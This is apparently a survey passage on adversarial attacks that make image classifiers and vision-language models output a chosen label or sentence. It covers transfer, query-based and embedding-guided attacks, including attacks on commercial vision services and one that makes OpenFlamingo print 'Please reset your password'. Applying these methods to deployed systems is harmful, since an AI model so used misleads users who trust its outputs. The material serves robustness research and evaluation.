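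The choice of target class can matter more when the attack is weaker. On ImageNet, a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method reached the easiest class on 100% of images, a random class on 2% and the hardest on none, even though Carlini and Wagner let it use any step size. An iterative version raised these rates to 100%, 99% and 98%, but it needed an average change of 0.03 to reach the hardest class, three times what Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

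With full access to the model and enough steps, targeting a chosen class mostly requires a larger perturbation. The one-step attack failed because its search was crude, since the adversarial examples it missed did exist. When the perturbation size is capped, attacks on classes that need larger changes succeed less often. For example, a limit of 2/255, or about 0.008, would allow the average change needed for a random ImageNet class but not for the hardest one.

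### Aiming at every wrong class

Targeted attacks are also useful to testers who don't care which error a model makes. They usually report a model's accuracy under an untargeted attack. When that attack fails on an image, either there is no adversarial example within the budget or the search missed one, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Testers can miss fewer by running a targeted attack toward each wrong class in turn and counting an image as broken if any run makes the model misclassify it.

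*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes the MultiTargeted attack, which runs projected gradient descent for each wrong class t to maximise zₜ − z_y, the logit of t minus that of the true class y. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's loss, this one compares t only with the true class. A run succeeds if any wrong class scores highest, even one other than t, so the attack is untargeted although target labels guide it.

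A direct untargeted attack can miss errors because it pursues whichever wrong class is currently closest to the true one. Suppose the input is a single number that may change by δ, where δ is between −1 and 1. Class B trails the true class A by 1 − 0.5δ, and class C trails A by 1 + 1.5δ. If the search starts at a positive δ, B is closer, so the search moves to δ = 1, where B is still 0.5 behind and the attack fails. If it starts at a negative δ, C is closer, and the search moves to δ = −1, where C has overtaken A. One random start therefore finds the error half the time, and two find it 75% of the time. Two runs, one aimed at B and the other at C, always find it. Gowal and colleagues use a similar example, and add a more extreme one in which two random starts succeed only 25% of the time.

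They repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an error was possible, the ordinary attack with two random starts found it 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. Aiming at each class found every error. The advantage of aiming at each class is therefore largest for models with few reachable wrong classes, and a good defence should produce such models.

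Gowal and colleagues also prove that if the model is exactly linear within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best perturbation. Deep networks are not linear, but adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, tends to make them nearly linear around each image. The guarantee does not hold without linearity, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which the ordinary attack does better.

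Their results on trained networks follow this pattern. They gave both attacks the same number of gradient computations and tuned the ordinary attack carefully. A robust CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 44.51% under the ordinary attack and 44.05% under the multi-targeted one. A second CIFAR-10 model had 53.70% and 53.07%, respectively. The ordinary attack was slightly better on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which is far from linear around the test images, leaving an accuracy of 88.21% against 88.43%. Adding random starts mattered more than the choice of loss on this model.

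A difference of half a percentage point can still change how models rank. Gowal and colleagues compared two ImageNet models, one of which had extra layers meant to remove adversarial noise. The ordinary attack showed a difference in robustness between them, but under the multi-targeted attack they were about equal. The extra layers may have left fewer wrong classes that an attack could reach, which would make the remaining ones harder for the ordinary attack to find.

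AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, made this kind of testing routine. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- an untargeted attack using cross-entropy and a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size
- the same search aimed at chosen classes, with a loss based on raw scores
- a targeted attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation
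- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients

The targeted loss in the second attack is (zₜ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2), where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The numerator is the same as Gowal and colleagues' loss. Because of the denominator, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, so an overconfident model's inflated scores can't mask the gradient.

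Both targeted attacks target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the source image. These are all the wrong classes in a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 in ImageNet. The untargeted version of FAB would need a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with hundreds of classes, while the targeted version compares only two classes at a time.

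Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of the same attacks. Outside MNIST, the targeted version lowered accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases for the projected gradient attack and 29 of 32 for FAB. The difference was often one to three percentage points, but much larger for some models. One CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks, because they had nine runs per image and the untargeted ones had five. Gowal and colleagues used equal computation and found smaller gains from targeting.

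Some of the apparent benefit of choosing a target class can come from the loss function. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests kept an accuracy of 89.48% under the untargeted cross-entropy attack and 0% under the targeted attack. An untargeted attack with their score-based loss had already reduced it to 0.49%, so choosing targets contributed almost nothing. Both the loss and the choice of targets mattered for the model that fell from 48.41% to 35.93%, since its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 56.64%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that margin loss was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Switching between losses during a single run made the attack stronger than using either alone.

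*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs all four of its attacks on 1,024 validation images at several perturbation budgets. Two of the attacks aim at particular classes, but the resulting accuracy measures untargeted robustness, not how often an attacker could obtain one specific label.

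## What changes when the attacker cannot see inside the model?

Nearly every attack in the previous section used gradients from the classifier under attack. An attacker without those gradients can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the victim, or send altered images to the victim and learn from its outputs. Transfer requires no contact with the victim until the perturbation is finished, but it works only if both networks err in the same way. Querying gives direct evidence about the victim, but only a little with each query. With either method, making the victim predict a chosen class is much harder than making it predict any wrong class.

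### Wrong answers transfer more easily than chosen ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to test on ImageNet whether an image altered to make one model give a target label also makes other models give that label. They used three ResNet classifiers, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and two classifiers with different architectures, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and chose by hand a target label for each that was very different in meaning from the true one. They then attacked one model at a time and tested the altered images on the other four.

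The untargeted examples transferred well, and the other models misclassified between 61% and 95% of them, depending on the pair of models. Random noise of about the same strength caused errors on only 14% to 33% of images, so poor image quality alone does not explain the misclassifications. But the perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness levels out of 255, more than a budget of 16/255 would allow. When Liu and colleagues used perturbations of only one or two levels, the surrogate still misclassified every image, but the other models classified at least 84% correctly.

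The targeted labels almost never transferred. The surrogate gave the chosen label for every image, but the other models gave it for only 0% to 4% of images. Raising the perturbation to about 31 levels did not help.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four models at once and tested the result on the fifth. The targeted version minimises

−log(Σ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x′)),

where pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that model i gives to the target label t, and each weight αᵢ is one quarter. They reasoned that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another.

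| Victim | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 0–1% | 11% |

Both targeted columns use perturbations of about 30 levels, so the improvement comes from the extra surrogates. The untargeted attack on four surrogates did better than the single-surrogate attack even though its perturbation was smaller, at about 17 levels against 23. Targeted success was lowest on GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which had no closely related model among their surrogates, whereas each ResNet victim had two other ResNets.

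Liu and colleagues also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial recognition service whose training data, model and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted examples computed on four surrogates, 76% produced labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% produced labels close to the target. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. People judged the matches generously. For example, an image aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, counted as a match when Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

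### Shared boundaries, different classes

To find out why errors transfer, Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. Every combination of the two is a point on a plane centred on the original photograph, and they recorded the label each model gave at each point.

Each of the five models gave the correct label only in a central region, and the edges of these regions lined up closely. An untargeted attack succeeds if it leaves the correct region, so a perturbation large enough to succeed on one model tended to succeed on the others too. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region that the other models lacked. A faint perturbation that lands in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why the smallest perturbations transferred badly.

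Outside the central region, the models' labels matched less often. Just beyond its edge, all three ResNets still produced the label "orange", but further out even their labels differed. Across the full set of photographs, when two models both misclassified an example computed on VGG-16, they produced the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. That is far above chance with 999 possible wrong labels, but an attacker cannot choose which label the models will share.

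No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so about 98% of labels had no targeted example there. This helps explain why single-step attacks, which search along one line, rarely reached a chosen class even on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues also drew a new plane through a targeted example computed on four surrogates. On this plane, the areas where those four models gave the target label coincided. ResNet-101, which they had left out, also had such an area with nearly the same centre, but it was much smaller.

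These maps are two-dimensional slices through a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, drawn around a single photograph. Liu and colleagues offer them as a partial explanation. They also found that different models' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, so the shared boundaries cannot come from a shared direction of steepest change.

### Hundreds of steps instead of twenty

For several years researchers took these results to mean that targeted transfer needed elaborate methods, such as training an extra network for every target class. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) attributed much of the difficulty to stopping the attacks too early. Untargeted attacks reach their best transfer rate within a few steps, and researchers had applied the same limit, usually 20 steps or fewer, to targeted attacks, which were still improving at that point. *A Survey on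 Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) accepts this explanation.

Extra steps help less with cross-entropy. Its gradient fades as the surrogate becomes certain of the target, just as it does in an untargeted attack when the model is certain of the true label. If zₜ is the target's raw score and pₜ its probability, then

L(x′, t) = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σ exp(zⱼ),

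and the derivative with respect to zₜ is −1 + pₜ. Suppose only one other class is in contention. When the target leads it by 5, pₜ is about 0.993 and the derivative is −0.007. At a lead of 10 it is about −0.00005. The surrogate is already convinced, so the loss gives almost no further push, although a victim with slightly different boundaries may need a larger lead.

Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced cross-entropy with the negative of the target's raw score, −zₜ. The derivative of this loss with respect to zₜ is −1 no matter how confident the surrogate becomes, so the attack can keep raising the score for hundreds of steps. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss did consistently worse in their tests.

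The fading gradient is probably not the whole explanation. The attacks in question use only the sign of each gradient entry, and shrinking all entries equally leaves the signs unchanged unless the computer rounds them to zero. But the two losses also point in different directions. Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − pₜ gives

−∇zₜ + Σ wⱼ∇zⱼ, summed over the other classes j,

where the weights wⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − pₜ) add up to 1. Cross-entropy therefore also pushes down whichever classes are the target's strongest rivals on the surrogate, and these may not be its rivals on the victim. The raw-score loss, usually called the logit loss, ignores the rivals and only raises the target.

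Zhao, Liu and Larson tested both losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with preset target labels and a budget of 16/255. To stop the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, they averaged gradients over successive steps, smoothed them across neighbouring pixels, and randomly resized and padded the image at every step. Only the resizing made a large difference by itself. The table gives targeted success after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

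| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6% | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2% |
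| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4% | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9% |

On the first pair, the two losses look similar after 20 steps but are 30 percentage points apart after 300. Running all 300 steps took about three seconds per image, so computing time was no reason to stop at 20.

Attacks still transferred poorly between some architectures. No single surrogate reached 10% success on Inception-v3, and Inception-v3 and VGG-16 were poor surrogates. ResNet and DenseNet have connections that let signals skip layers, which earlier research had linked to better transfer. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that Inception's unusually intricate design makes it hard to transfer attacks to, but they left the question open.

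Stopping an attack early could even change which loss ranked higher. Po+Trip, an earlier loss, makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds. In a test with several surrogates similar to the victim, its success rate was higher than cross-entropy's after 20 steps (56.8% versus 51.6%) but lower after 100 (84.4% versus 87.7%).

Testing only easy targets could mislead in the same way, because cross-entropy beat the logit loss on those targets but did much worse on hard ones. When the target was the class the model ranked second on the clean image, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the logit loss on 52.8%.

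They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, using 100 images it had originally recognised and perturbations computed on four different surrogates. The service returns up to ten labels. The target appeared among them for 18% of images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy, while the true class disappeared from the labels for 51% of images with either loss.

When Zhao, Liu and Larson removed the perturbation budget, the noise began to show recognisable features of the target class. They conclude that a targeted attack has to add features that many networks associate with that class. An untargeted attack can succeed by disrupting patterns that mean nothing to a person.

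### What later methods add

According to *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the logit loss keeps raising the target's score and its lead over the rivals, but over many steps it also raises the rivals' scores. With cross-entropy, the scores and the lead rise quickly in the first few steps and then level off. The paper therefore calibrates the raw scores to keep the lead growing. One version divides every score by a constant before computing cross-entropy. With a constant of 5, a lead of 10 becomes a lead of 2, pₜ drops from 0.99995 to 0.88, and the gradient becomes useful again. The best calibration depends on the surrogate, so an attacker with a new surrogate has to search for it. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) normalises the scores instead of using a fixed calibration, which also beat the logit loss in its tests.

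*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) optimizes the perturbation on both the whole image and a random crop at every step. The attack pushes both towards the target class and rewards similarity between their internal features. A perturbation that works on any crop depends less on what the source image shows. Each step takes two passes through the surrogate, while some competing methods need five or more. The gain was small when the method was combined with the logit loss, because the raw score can grow without limit and soon outweighs the similarity term.

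Generators trained for each class, such as the one by Naseer and colleagues described earlier, take far more preparation. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared that generator with their own logit attack on ten target classes. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the generator reached 79.6% on DenseNet-121 and the logit attack 75.9%. With four ResNets, the generator reached 92.9% and the logit attack 99.4%. With four ResNets and half the budget, the generator reached 63.2% and the logit attack 92.6%. They attribute the generator's larger drop to the large patterns it draws, which are typical of the class and need a larger budget.

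### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and, by default, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks ran for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300. They tested the attacks on four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defended systems.

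They ran several methods for both goals. The five below all compute gradients on transformed versions of the image or with randomly varied operations. The published averages cover all 13 models. The last two columns average the published rates for only the seven undefended models other than the surrogate, which is closer to the usual meaning of "transfer".

| Method | Untargeted, all 13 | Targeted, all 13 | Untargeted, 7 victims | Targeted, 7 victims |
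|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 91.2% | 37.7% | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 23.8% | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 23.6% | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| STM | 73.0% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 15.1% |

Most of these methods succeeded less than a third as often on the seven victim models when they had to cause a chosen error rather than any error, even with thirty times as many steps. The success rate of L2T, which learns a new combination of image transformations at each step, fell by only about eight percentage points. Targeted transfer can therefore be common, even across quite different architectures, but it depends much more on the method than untargeted transfer does.

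Success at one goal is also a poor predictor of success at the other. On the seven victims, OPS ranked first of the five at causing any error but fourth at causing a chosen one. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, also ranked different transfer methods first for the two goals. Wang and colleagues describe a method called Everywhere as the best targeted attack based on image transformations, but its average of 41.3% is well below the 56.6% they report for L2T.

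The benchmark also shows the limits of using several surrogates. Wang and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' basic method to four convolutional networks and tested the result on the four transformers. The untargeted version succeeded on 32% to 68% of images, and the targeted version on less than 1%. Liu and colleagues had tested only convolutional networks, where the approach worked much better.

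Absolute success rates depend on the test setup. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, the logit attack reached 62.7% in Zhao, Liu and Larson's test and 22.8% in the benchmark, both at 16/255 and 300 steps. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark's smaller images and its default setup, which includes gradient averaging but not random resizing.

### Learning from the victim's answers

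A query attack needs no surrogate. If the victim returns a score for every class, the attacker can see progress before the label changes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts from the source image covered in faint vertical stripes. At each step it recolours a randomly placed square within the budget and sends the result to the victim. It keeps the change only if this shrinks the true class's lead over its closest rival or, in a targeted attack, the strongest other class's lead over the target. Even a rise in the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 shows that a square helped.

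A decision-based attack, which uses only the model's output labels, starts from an image that already gets the desired label and moves it closer to the source image while keeping that label. If the attacker instead started from a source image of a mug and wanted "dalmatian", nearly every slightly altered mug would still be labelled "mug", and the attacker could not tell whether a change had brought the image closer to "dalmatian".

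*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack to work on networks of ImageNet size. The untargeted version can start from random noise, because any wrong label will do. Noise is very unlikely to get one particular label out of 1,000, so the targeted version starts from a picture that the model already assigns to the target class. It then takes small random steps along the edge of that class towards the source image, discarding every step that loses the label. In one example, it started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only the cat, but the model still labelled the image "dalmatian".

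Although a label defines success, the starting picture is a form of image guidance because it shows where in the space of images the target class can be found. It supplies actual pixels, whereas the target images described earlier supply an embedding to match. The attack then removes as much of the starting picture as possible. Starting from a different dalmatian picture could lead to a different and possibly worse result.

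### How many queries each goal needs

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) makes better use of the model's answers than the Boundary Attack because it also uses failed steps, which the Boundary Attack discards. It first finds the edge of the target class by repeatedly halving the distance between the starting picture and the source image. At the edge, it sends the model many copies, each shifted slightly in a random direction, and records which ones keep the target label. The average of φ · uᵦ approximates the gradient, where uᵦ is the b-th random direction and φ is +1 if the copy keeps the label and −1 if it does not.

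They compared the two attacks on both goals. Since a decision-based attack starts with a successful image, they reported how small the perturbation had become after a fixed number of queries. The table gives the perturbation's median Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attacked model was a ResNet, and they chose the target classes at random.

| Dataset | Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
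|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| | | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| | Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | | Targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| | | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| | Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |

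On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump reached a perturbation length of 0.21 after 5,000 untargeted queries and after 20,000 targeted ones, so targeting a chosen class took four times as many queries. On ImageNet, it took more than twenty times as many, because both attacks had a larger perturbation after 20,000 targeted queries than after 1,000 untargeted ones. A perturbation of length 10.95 on ImageNet changes each pixel by about seven brightness levels on average.

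In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the untargeted attack brought 70% to 90% of images to within about four brightness levels per pixel of the originals in 1,000 queries. The targeted attack needed 2,000 to 5,000 queries to do the same.

They attribute the difference to the targeted attack's stricter condition and to its arbitrary starting picture, which can lead the search into a dead end. The starting points were also unequal, because the untargeted runs began with the source image mixed with just enough noise to change its label, whereas the targeted runs began with an unrelated photograph. A better starting picture might therefore save many queries.

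Part of the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks would remain even with unlimited queries. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack until it stopped improving, which took about 1.2 million queries per image for untargeted attacks on one ImageNet model. On VGG-19, the final targeted perturbations were almost six times as long as the untargeted ones. For Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on the same network, the ratio was about three.

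How practical it is to send thousands of queries depends on the service. When Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would have taken about eleven minutes. They point out that a service can also charge for each query, or flag a user who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. An attacker can also combine queries with a surrogate model, using the surrogate to choose which changes to try on the victim. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks guided by a surrogate needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations.

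## Can a written description serve as the target?

To use a sentence c as the target, the attacker encodes it once with CLIP's text encoder, which gives a fixed embedding G(c), and then changes the source image to

maximise cos(E(x + δ), G(c)), with no pixel of δ larger than ε,

where cos is the cosine similarity. The gradients pass only through the image encoder E, so the attacker does not need the language model that will eventually write the answer.

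A written description works very well as the target when the attacker can access the encoder. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageBind, which embeds images, texts and sounds in one shared space. They paired 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen labels, written as phrases such as "A photo of a dog". Before the attack, a photograph's similarity averaged 0.29 to its own label and 0.09 to the random one. A perturbation of 1/255 raised the similarity to the random label to 0.57, and a perturbation of 16/255 raised it to 0.96. When ImageBind classified the images by their closest label, it assigned the random label to 93% of them with the smaller perturbation and 100% with the larger.

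The perturbed images matched the text far more closely than real photographs do. A weaker match can fool a classifier, because the target label only has to be closer to the image than the other labels are. Generating new content from the embedding takes a closer match. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only queries, a similarity of 0.26 was enough to fool the classifier on 98% of images, but an image generator using the same embeddings almost never produced the target. After more queries raised the similarity to 0.37, the generator produced it 38% of the time.

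### Exact sentences

An attacker with full access to a vision-language model can alter an image to raise the probability of each token of an exact sentence. This requires computing gradients through both the language model and the image encoder. Schlarmann and Hein did this to OpenFlamingo and counted an attack as successful only if the whole sentence appeared in the model's output.

The success rate depended heavily on the target sentence. After 500 steps at a budget of 1/255, OpenFlamingo produced "Please reset your password" for 52% of images, but "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" for only 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 84%. OpenFlamingo can also take example images with captions before the image it describes. When the attack perturbed four such examples along with the main image, the rates at 1/255 rose to 86% and 23%.

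An embedding target gives the attacker much less control over wording. It can move an image towards the meaning of a sentence, and the victim model then describes that meaning without necessarily repeating the sentence. "Please reset your password" would be a poor embedding target because it is an instruction and doesn't describe a scene. However, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a public encoder and try it on a model whose parameters are secret.

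### AttackVLM

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of text and image targets for such transfer attacks, with a method known as AttackVLM. They used the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set as source images and gave each a random caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as its target text. They limited the perturbation to 8/255 and ran each transfer attack for 100 steps.

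They compared two objectives:

- Text matching maximises the similarity between the perturbed image and the target caption.
- Image matching maximises the similarity between the perturbed image and a picture that Stable Diffusion generated from the caption.

Text matching looked far better on the surrogate. With CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, the unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to the target captions. Text matching raised this to 0.570, and image matching to 0.302. But the generated pictures, which showed what the captions described, scored 0.313, about the same as image matching and well below text matching. Another CLIP encoder and BLIP, an image-captioning model, showed the same pattern.

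Zhao and colleagues then gave the perturbed images to other models, usually with the question "what is the content of this image?", and measured how similar each answer was to the target caption. These scores compare two texts, so they are on a different scale from the surrogate scores. Answers about unaltered images scored around 0.4, which is the baseline for judging the attacks. The table gives averages over five CLIP text encoders.

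| Victim | Unaltered image | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Image matching beat text matching on all four victim models, although text matching did better on the surrogate. The evidence comes mostly from UniDiffuser and MiniGPT-4, because neither objective had much effect on the other two. Zhao and colleagues also tested BLIP and BLIP-2, but the paper gives them identical text-matching scores for every encoder. At least one row is probably a copying error, so the table above leaves both models out.

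The last column adds a refinement that queries the victim. The attacker submits 100 slightly different copies of the perturbed image and measures how much closer each answer is to the target caption than the answer for the unmodified copy. The average of the random changes, weighted by these improvements, approximates a gradient. The attack repeats this for eight steps within the same overall budget. The refinement also uses the caption as its target, but compares the caption with the victim's answer, which is also text. It helped most on Img2Prompt and LLaVA, where transfer alone had achieved little.

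The answers matched the target's meaning only loosely. For the target "A painting of two mice in the study room", MiniGPT-4 described two raccoons sitting at a table with a book and a pen. Such an answer receives partial credit in the similarity score, but that score isn't enough to determine whether the attack succeeded.

### A second comparison

In *Chain of Attack* (2025), Xie, Bie and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different CLIP surrogate and mostly different victims, again at 8/255 and 100 steps. They also had a language model score each answer 1 if it matched the target text, 0.5 if it matched neither the target nor the original image, and 0 if it still matched the original.

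The published "targeted" success rate is the average of these points, so an answer that is merely wrong counts as half a targeted success. The share of full successes is twice the targeted rate minus a second published figure, the share of answers that scored either 1 or 0.5. For text matching on ViECap, for example, this is 2 × 69.3 − 79.9, or about 59%.

| Victim | CLIP score, text / image | Published targeted rate, text / image | Implied full successes, text / image |
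|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 0.770 / 0.754 | 69.3 / 76.6% | 59 / 67% |
| SmallCap | 0.558 / 0.658 | 22.1 / 47.1% | 17 / 42% |
| UniDiffuser | 0.656 / 0.700 | 80.2 / 90.0% | 65 / 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.447 / 0.449 | 3.0 / 2.6% | under 1% for both |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.446 / 0.452 | 2.7 / 3.6% | under 1% for both |

Image matching produced more full successes on all three victims where either attack worked. On ViECap, text matching had the higher average similarity but fewer successes, so which attack looks better depends on the measure. The UniDiffuser similarity scores are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence, but the judge's scores are new.

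### Why a closer match can transfer worse

Zhao and colleagues suggest that text matching overfits to one encoder, finding changes that raise that encoder's image-text similarity but have little effect on another's. The surrogate scores fit this explanation, because no ordinary picture of the target scores near 0.570. Image matching has a natural stopping point, since a perturbed image that perfectly matches the generated picture is only as similar to the caption as that picture is.

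The transfer tests in *Adversarial Illusions* also show how closely a text-guided perturbation can depend on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a CLIP encoder built as a vision transformer. These succeeded on 100% of images against ImageBind, whose image encoder has the same origin, but on 0% against a CLIP encoder built as a ResNet. When they used both CLIP encoders as surrogates, the success rates were 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP, which builds on the ResNet version. The tests didn't include an image-matching attack for comparison, so they don't show that text targets overfit more than image targets do.

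Another explanation is the modality gap, which is CLIP's tendency to place images and texts in separate regions of the shared embedding space. A caption's embedding differs from a photograph's partly because of what the caption describes and partly because it is text. An attack that maximises an image's similarity to a caption can improve its score by reducing both differences. The perturbed image's embedding then ends up among the text embeddings, where a model trained on image embeddings has had few training examples.

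Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, tested this directly. They averaged the embeddings of many images and many texts, and took the direction from the first average to the second as an axis, ĝ. Their attack solves

maximise cos(E(x + δ), G(c)) + λ · ⟨G(c) − E(x + δ), ĝ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which here measures how far apart the two embeddings lie along the axis. A positive λ keeps the perturbed image on the image side, a negative λ pushes it to the text side, and λ = 0 gives ordinary text matching.

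The attacks had full access to a CLIP encoder and a large perturbation budget of 32/255. The embeddings of 350 perturbed photographs were then passed to captioning models that played no part in the attack. Each target was a random ImageNet class, and an attack succeeded if that class was among the ten closest to the caption. Each run stopped once it reached a set similarity to the target, and the table gives each attack's best result over several such thresholds.

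| Attack | Captioner trained on MS-COCO | Captioner trained on Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching only (λ = 0) | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Kept on the image side (λ = 0.5) | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| Pushed to the text side (λ = −0.5) | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Same formula with a random axis | 37.1% | 48.6% |

Position along the axis mattered, whereas all the variants tested for classification succeeded almost every time. The results also make overfitting less likely to be the complete explanation. The captioners used the same encoder as the attack, so the attack did not have to transfer between encoders, yet a closer match to the text did not always produce more successes. In a similar test on ImageBind, text matching alone succeeded on 48% of images at a similarity of 0.6 and on 45% at 0.7.

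The captioners' lack of experience with text embeddings cannot be the full explanation either. Sawai and Zhou also tested a captioner trained on text embeddings, which should have favoured images on the text side, but it produced the target for 72.0% of images kept on the image side and 57.4% of those pushed to the text side. Doubling λ to 1.0 strengthened the pressure towards the image side but lowered the best success rate. When the task was to retrieve a matching photograph from a gallery, keeping images on the image side did worse at five of nine similarity levels and better at three.

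Both explanations have some support. Overfitting is consistent with the poor transfer between encoders, and the modality gap accounts for failures that occur without any transfer. No experiment described here distinguishes between them in the setting where Zhao and colleagues found the reversal, in which the victim model uses a different encoder and the perturbation is small.

### Adding text to an image target

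Text may still contribute something when an image remains the main guide. Chain of Attack, the method Xie and colleagues propose, mixes the two:

F = α · E(image) + (1 − α) · G(caption).

The attack computes this mixture of image and text for the source image, the target and the current perturbed image. Stable Diffusion generates the target image from the target text, and a language model reduces the text to visible details. A captioning model describes the perturbed image again at every step, so the text part of the mixture changes along with the pixels. In one example, the captions went from a bird in a park to two boys at a baseball game. The loss moves the perturbed image's mixture closer to the target's and further from the source's.

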